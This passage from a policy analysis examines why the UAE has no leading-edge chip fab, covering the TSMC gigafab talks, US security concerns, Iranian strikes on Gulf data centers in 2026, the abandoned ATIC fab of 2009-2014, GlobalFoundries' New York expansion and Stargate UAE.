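The concern about people was better founded. Wu (2025) reports in *TSMC flags delays in Japan after ‘warm’ talks with Trump* that Wei had told Trump that finishing the Arizona expansion in five years would be "very, very difficult" because skilled workers were scarce. TSMC was also postponing its second fab in Japan. Wei blamed traffic around the first one, but Wu noted that the American expansion had made the Japanese fab less urgent. TSMC's foreign projects do seem to compete with each other, and a complex of six fabs would have added greatly to that competition.

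The officials also feared that a fab in the UAE could benefit China or Iran. The evidence on the UAE's ties to China was mixed. According to Lawfare, G42 had reportedly sold its holdings in Chinese companies and removed up to $2 billion of Chinese hardware from its data centers. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* reports that Emirati officials told visiting American scholars they were decoupling from China, though the Emirati embassy had arranged some of the scholars' meetings. Some Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would make a complete break. Lawfare also reports that a delegation of 140 senior Emirati officials went to China to discuss investments, including in emerging technologies. Mubadala, which was to play the central role in the fabs proposed in 2024, took part. The visit shows that the likely owner of the fabs wanted to keep doing business with China, though not that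 the UAE would have leaked TSMC's methods.

These officials considered a fab much riskier than a data center run largely by American companies. The United States can refuse to sell a data center more chips, and the chips it already has lose value as better ones appear. The United States can also regulate how data centers use their chips. Under the November 2026 rule, operators need a license to use advanced chips to provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to the UAE Embassy, G42 is also testing a system that cryptographically tracks the work done on its AI chips and lets American partners check it in real time.

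A fab would give the UAE its own source of chips and, in time, people who knew how to make them. If the country later moved closer to China, the United States could not take that knowledge back.

The argument about knowledge is stronger than the one about supply. Washington could cut off a fab's parts and chemicals, as in Nanjing, and the fab would soon have trouble making good chips. A fab also needs designs, and most of the best AI chip designs come from American companies. But engineers can take what they have learned to another employer. The size of this risk would have depended on whom TSMC hired. If it had staffed the complex mainly with its own people from Taiwan, as it probably would have had to at first, few Emirati engineers would have learned much for years.

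### The case for a Gulf fab

Some of Trump's advisers wanted the United States to share more of its chip technology abroad, according to Notebookcheck. Their reasoning is clearer in the debate over data centers, where the argument is that countries that build their AI industries with American technology have less reason to adopt China's. Soliman, whom the UAE Embassy quotes, argued that Gulf data centers aligned with American firms would help the United States compete with China across the Middle East, Africa and South Asia. Some Biden officials had likewise warned that strict controls could drive customers to China once it had good chips to sell. Others thought this was a distant prospect and wanted to use the American lead to demand more.

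This argument is stronger for chips than for fabs. The UAE could one day buy Chinese AI chips instead of Nvidia's, but no Chinese foundry could have built it a leading-edge complex comparable to TSMC's. Refusing the gigafab therefore risked annoying the UAE but would not have sent the project to a Chinese rival.

Supporters also pointed to the UAE's wealth. The country has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in its partnership with the United States. Brett McGurk, who coordinated Middle East policy at the National Security Council and now advises the technology company Cisco, doubted that the United States could win the AI race without partners that had "massive capital" and "ready access to energy." Cisco does business in the Gulf, so McGurk is not neutral, but his point is sound for data centers. TSMC had little need for capital or energy, but the American companies that were short of its chips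 by 2026 had more to gain.

The best reason to build a fab in the Gulf was to depend less on Taiwan. Six large fabs elsewhere would reduce the harm from a war or blockade, but they would not fully replace Taiwan, where TSMC develops its new processes. Fabs in Arizona already served this purpose in the United States, so the UAE appealed to Washington mainly because someone else would pay for the fabs there.

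### Wei's denial

On June 3, 2025, four days after Bloomberg's report, someone at TSMC's annual shareholders' meeting asked about a possible fab in the Middle East. "Two words: we won't," Wei replied, according to The Tribune's *TSMC has no plans to set up manufacturing plant in Middle East*. His reason was that TSMC had no customers there. He said the company builds where demand is strong, near its largest clients, and dismissed the reports as rumors, like earlier talk that TSMC might buy a stake in Intel.

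This answer was mostly consistent with the press reports, although Xataka On's *TSMC Wants to Build a Chip Factory in the UAE* saw a conflict. Bloomberg had written that TSMC was evaluating a project that might be years away, and a company can hold meetings about a project and then decide against it. Wei came closest to contradicting the reports when he called them rumors, but the published accounts of his remarks include no specific denial of the meetings with Witkoff and MGX. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC quashes UAE fab rumors* concluded that he had ruled the project out "at least for now," which seems a fair reading.

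His reason was accurate but may have been incomplete. An Emirati data center buys finished processors from Nvidia, so TSMC's customer is Nvidia, not the data center's owner. But TSMC also considers what governments offer, and it built in Japan only after Tokyo had promised commitments and incentives. Chips are light enough to ship anywhere by air, so a factory need not be near its customers.

Wei also had a political reason to be blunt. He had recently pledged to invest another $100 billion in Arizona, and the Trump administration was threatening tariffs of up to 100 percent on Taiwanese chips. Some of Trump's officials opposed a rival site in the Gulf, so it was a bad time to seem interested in one.

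### New permissions and a war

The UAE's relations with Washington have improved since Wei's answer. The White House authorized exports of American AI chips to the country, and in May 2026 the Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, confirmed that the first advanced Nvidia chips had arrived. On January 14, 2026, the UAE signed the Pax Silica declaration, part of a US State Department initiative on economic security and AI supply chains. It joined South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, the home countries of Samsung, Tokyo Electron and ASML. Membership might make it easier to trust the UAE with chipmaking tools, but the UAE Embassy's description of the group doesn't mention a plan for a fab.

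The day after the United States and Israel began their strikes on Iran in 2026, Iran sent swarms of drones against American data centers in the Gulf, according to the Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). The drones damaged an Amazon facility in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain, and both were still mostly offline more than six months later. In September, Amazon said it could not recover data stored only in one of its three UAE availability zones (separate groups of data centers), according to Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). Industrial plants were also in danger, as the damage to Borouge's petrochemical complex at Ruwais had shown.

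The attacks continued for months. In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Tangermann (2026) wrote in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* that, in mid-September, the war showed no sign of ending.

Such an attack would probably disrupt a fab more than a data center. Amazon could tell its clients to move their data to other regions. A foundry's customers could not switch as easily, because engineers adapt each chip design to a particular manufacturing process, and in 2026 the other fabs that could make the chip had little spare capacity. Even a near miss could ruin wafers by shaking the machines, cutting the power or letting smoke into the cleanroom. The UAE has considered putting data centers underground,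 according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, but burying six fabs along with their water, gas and chemical systems would be much harder.

The attacks weakened the best argument for the gigafab. The purpose of building outside Taiwan was to have a supply of chips that a war could not stop, and TSMC could build more safely in Arizona. The UAE is not necessarily a worse place for a fab than Taiwan, which is also exposed to war, and having fabs in both places is safer than relying on one if the same war is unlikely to hit both.

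The same war raised the UAE's standing in Washington. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, as one reason for relaxing the controls in July. Permission has not been enough to secure investment, even in data centers. Officials had announced OpenAI as the first tenant of a 5-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi, but the company had not signed a lease by September, according to the Journal's sources.

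## What Abu Dhabi's chip money has built, from 2009 to 2026

Abu Dhabi first tried to build a fab at home more than a decade before the talks with TSMC and Samsung. It owned a foundry then, so it did not have to persuade an outside company to come.

### The fab beside the airport

In 2009 Abu Dhabi's state-owned Advanced Technology Investment Company (ATIC) took over the factories of the American processor maker AMD and turned them into GlobalFoundries, with AMD as a minority partner. By 2011 Mubadala owned ATIC. GlobalFoundries had fabs in Germany and Singapore and was building another in New York state. In June 2010 GlobalFoundries and ATIC chose a three-square-kilometre site next to Abu Dhabi's international airport for the Gulf's first fab, which they planned to start building in 2012 and open in 2015.

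ATIC estimated the cost at $6 billion to $7 billion, according to MEED. It described this as the price of an advanced fab "anywhere in the world in 2015", so the estimate probably didn't include the extra cost of starting an industry from nothing in the Gulf.

The fab was to make 32-nanometer chips, and perhaps 28-nanometer ones, for phones and laptops. These numbers name generations of manufacturing process, with smaller numbers for newer generations. MEED reported in May 2011 that 32 nanometers was the current generation, so the fab would have opened behind the leaders unless ATIC updated the plan, which it expected to do. ATIC hoped for up to 2,000 jobs inside the plant and another 3,000 to 4,000 outside it. Sami Issa, who ran ATIC's development work in the emirate, called the skills shortage its most significant challenge. Bruck described much the same shortage in 2024.

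In November 2011 ATIC's chief executive, Ibrahim Ajami, announced that construction of the Abu Dhabi fab would not start in 2012. He blamed the volatile world economy and said the board had decided that "we should not have another facility right now", according to The National's *Chip maker delays plan for factory in capital*. Analysts told the paper that foundries already had enough capacity and that demand for computers was weakening. The research firm Gartner had cut its forecast of PC market growth from 9.3 percent to 3.8 percent. ATIC would concentrate on the New York fab, which had already cost it over $4 billion, and decide toward the end of 2012 when to restart the Abu Dhabi project.

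Unnamed sources gave MEED another explanation. They said Intel had put on hold a plant in Dalian, China, that was going to use components from Abu Dhabi. This seems doubtful, since Intel made most of its own chips and was AMD's main rival. A GlobalFoundries spokesman also told MEED that the company had not "established a concrete timeline" for the fab, which is odd for a project with a published site, price and opening date. Perhaps the foundry's managers had always been less committed to the project than their owner was.

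By January 2014, construction beside the airport had not started. Ajami told Reuters that Mubadala had committed another $9 billion to $10 billion to expanding the New York fab, according to Al Arabiya's *Abu Dhabi’s ATIC to invest up to $10bn in U.S. chip plant*. The fab, which opened in 2012, could process about 60,000 wafers a month, and ATIC wanted it to make 20- and 14-nanometer chips. ATIC continued to fund research and training in the UAE.

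By ATIC's estimate, the new money for New York would have paid for the Abu Dhabi fab with at least $2 billion to spare, so a lack of money did not stop it. Unlike TSMC and Samsung in 2024, the foundry did not need persuading, and none of the published explanations mentions American objections. The fab was not built even without the obstacles that people usually blame for the later failures.

The postponement is weak evidence on its own, because a slump in PC sales is a good reason to delay a fab anywhere. The 2014 decision is stronger evidence, because ATIC was ready to spend again by then and chose the site that already had machines, trained staff and suppliers. It was not yet making a profit, and expanding an existing fab could produce chips sooner than building a new one. The same reasoning would favor existing sites in almost every later round of investment, which makes it hard for a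 country to get its first fab from a company that already has several.

GlobalFoundries, which Abu Dhabi owned, stopped developing its 7-nanometer process in 2018 and has since concentrated on less advanced chips. If Abu Dhabi wanted a fab that could make the best AI chips, it had to look to another company.

### Chip projects in the Gulf

As of December 2026, the UAE has no leading-edge fab. No company has announced one or begun to build one, and no American license for one is publicly known. The lack of a known license is the weakest evidence, because Washington keeps most applications confidential, but a building site of that size would be hard to hide.

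The whole region has few chip projects of any kind. In October 2026, MEED's *Gulf chip ambitions focus on design over fabs* (2026) put their value at $833 million, compared with $1.68 trillion for the global pipeline. That is about 0.05 percent of the world total and less than 4 percent of the price of one leading-edge fab, even at Hutcheson's $23 billion. The comparison is rough because a pipeline may include projects that are never built, and the totals depend heavily on what counts as a chip project. But even if the regional figure were ten times as high, it would still cover only about a third of the price of a fab. MEED found that the Gulf states were putting chip design and assembly ahead of fabrication.

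The UAE's main project of this kind is for military use. On May 7, 2026, Lockheed Martin (2026) announced an agreement with the Tawazun Council, an Emirati defense agency, to set up a facility that designs and assembles chiplets, small chips joined in one package to work together as a processor. Halcon, part of the Emirati defense group EDGE, will put the processors into targeting and guidance systems, and Khalifa University will have a research center that trains Emiratis in chip design.

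The announcement gives no cost, capacity or opening date, though it says the UAE has "entered the execution phase". It also mentions no wafer production, so the chiplets will presumably come from foundries abroad. This limits the independence the UAE can gain from the project, which an EDGE executive described as a step toward "sovereign microelectronics capability". The project makes more sense as a way into the industry, because it follows the order Bruck recommended, with assembly before fabrication, and gives local engineers a customer that will pay for their work even if it costs more than an imported part.

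### GlobalFoundries in New York

GlobalFoundries has continued to expand mostly in the United States. In July 2021 it announced a second fab in Malta, New York, where Mubadala's money had gone in 2014, which would double the site's capacity (GlobalFoundries, 2021). The US government later awarded the company up to $1.5 billion for projects there and in Vermont (US Department of Commerce, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces CHIPS Incentives Award with GlobalFoundries*). In June 2025 the company raised its American plans to $16 billion (The National, *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries plans $16bn investment to expand US semiconductor manufacturing*). It received another $300 million for research in July 2026 (The National, *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries wins $300 million US award to develop faster chips*, 2026).

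GlobalFoundries broke ground on a new fab at Malta, New York, on November 13, 2026, more than five years after announcing one. Japan is paying for the fab under a trade deal with the Trump administration, in which the country pledged to invest $550 billion in the United States. Up to $21 billion of this will go into two fabs that GlobalFoundries will run. The first will cost about $10 billion and should open in 2029, with $570 million in state incentives, according to Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries breaks ground on first Japan-funded fab in New York* (2026). Each would produce about 900,000 wafers a year. The partners will decide before the end of 2028 whether to build the second, and GlobalFoundries' chief executive, Tim Breen, said they would not build it "if the market isn't there", according to Dina's *GlobalFoundries to run two Japan-funded fabs as US stake rises to 7%* (2026).

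These terms resemble what Abu Dhabi reportedly offered TSMC and Samsung in 2024. The Japanese deal settles some points that accounts of the Emirati offer left unclear. According to Dina, the US government and Japanese interests will jointly own the fabs, and GlobalFoundries will earn fees for at least 20 years. In a separate agreement, the US government's stake in GlobalFoundries will rise from 3 to 7 percent.

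So a foundry will accept such an arrangement, at least for a site it already runs and chips it already knows how to make. The new fabs will supply carmakers, industry and communications networks, and the early customers include Apple and the Japanese chipmaker Renesas. Japan also had a reason to pay for factories in another country, since the investment was part of its trade deal. The UAE, by contrast, would have wanted a foreign company's best technology at home, and it had no large chip market to offer in exchange.

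Abu Dhabi could have asked for a fab of the same kind at home. It would cost about $10 billion, a tenth of the sum reported in 2024, and GlobalFoundries, which Mubadala controls, could run it. Breen said in October that the whole industry was short of supply, so weak demand no longer explains why Abu Dhabi has no fab. GlobalFoundries does have other shareholders to consider, having sold stock to the public in 2021, and several of its customers want chips made in America. The fab would also make older kinds of chips, which would do little for the UAE's AI plans. Still, Abu Dhabi has apparently not revived even this cheaper project, which suggests that it no longer considers a fab at home worth the trouble for its own sake.

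Jobs have become a weaker reason for a government to build a chip factory, because each billion dollars now creates far fewer of them. ATIC expected up to 2,000 jobs at its $6 billion fab, or up to about 330 per billion. GlobalFoundries expects a little over 1,000 manufacturing jobs from its two new fabs at Malta, or about 50 per billion, which is close to TSMC's early figure for Phoenix. Inflation accounts for some of the difference.

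GlobalFoundries also has a small role in the supply of AI chips. On October 8, 2026, it announced a five-year, $2 billion agreement to make silicon interposers for TSMC at its plant in Malta, New York. An interposer is a thin layer of silicon that sits between the chips and the rest of the package and holds the wires for signals and power. Volume production should begin in the first half of 2028, according to Taipei Times' *GlobalFoundries rallies after US$2bn TSMC deal* (2026). TSMC will therefore do business with Abu Dhabi's foundry, but in the United States and on a modest scale. The agreement is worth about $400 million a year, less than 1 percent of TSMC's capital budget for 2026.

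### MGX and Stargate UAE

MGX, which discussed the gigafab with TSMC in 2025, has raised $49 billion through an AI fund, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*. That would pay for one leading-edge fab at the highest cost estimate or two at the lowest. MGX invests in all areas of AI technology, so it can put money into chips without owning a factory.

The UAE's agreement with Washington also directs some Emirati money to the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that if the UAE buys a significant number of AI chips, it must pay for American data centers that hold an equal number, The National reported.

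The largest project at home is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt data center cluster that G42's subsidiary Khazna is building in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. It will cost $30 billion, within the range of estimates for one leading-edge fab, and is the first part of the planned 5-gigawatt campus. Construction began in 2025, and by that December more than 5,000 people were working on the site.

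The first 200 megawatts are slightly late. In December 2025 Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, promised them for the third quarter of 2026, according to Kamel's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*. By June the target was the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). The original deadline had passed by October 26, when EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still gave 2026 as the expected date. A fab started at the same time would probably not open before 2027 or 2028, based on Wei's figure of two to three years.

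The supply of chips for the data center has depended on Washington as well. In November 2025 the United States allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, when the UAE had only a "couple of thousand", as Al Mubarak put it. The study that Altman presented at the White House assumed 2 million chips for 5 gigawatts, or 2.5 kilowatts each. At that rate:

35,000 × 2.5 kW = 87,500 kW, or about 88 megawatts

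This is less than half of the first phase. The limit has mattered less since G42 gained its temporary exemption from licensing in July 2026.

The war with Iran has changed the plans for the rest of the campus. In April Iran's armed forces issued a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and mapped its location, near an air base that hosts American troops. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising the project, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Four of them said it would probably become a network of sites across the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometre campus. Officials were also considering air defenses and blast-resistant concrete, and might put the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it continually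 reviewed the details, which doesn't contradict the sources. Reuters could not determine how close the new plan was to completion or what it would cost.

A data center developer can spread the risk across several sites because the halls can run separately. But six fabs gain much of their efficiency from sharing one site's gas and water systems and repair crews. The UAE would have had to choose between an efficient gigafab that was easy to attack and a scattered one that cost more to run.

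### Where TSMC and Samsung are building

In July 2026 TSMC announced another $100 billion for manufacturing in the United States (Associated Press, *GlobalFoundries to open 2 new chip plants in New York*, 2026). The increase matches the amount news reports gave in 2024 for the Emirati projects. It brought TSMC's Arizona program to $265 billion, which, with the company's other projects at home and abroad, gives its engineers work well into the 2030s. TSMC loses few sales by staying out of the Gulf because Emirati data centers buy its chips through its American customers.

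Samsung is concentrating on South Korea and Texas. Industry sources said in July 2026 that it planned to start operating the first fab at its new Yongin complex, south of Seoul, in 2029, one to two years ahead of schedule, according to Al-Ittihad's *«سامسونج» تقدم موعد افتتاح أول مصنع للرقائق في «يونغ إن» إلى 2029* (2026). After the delays of 2024, the earlier date suggests that Samsung is probably now more worried about missing sales than about idle machines. This does not prove that its foundry has recovered, since much of the new demand is for memory, but it gives Samsung less reason to build in a country where it has no fabs.
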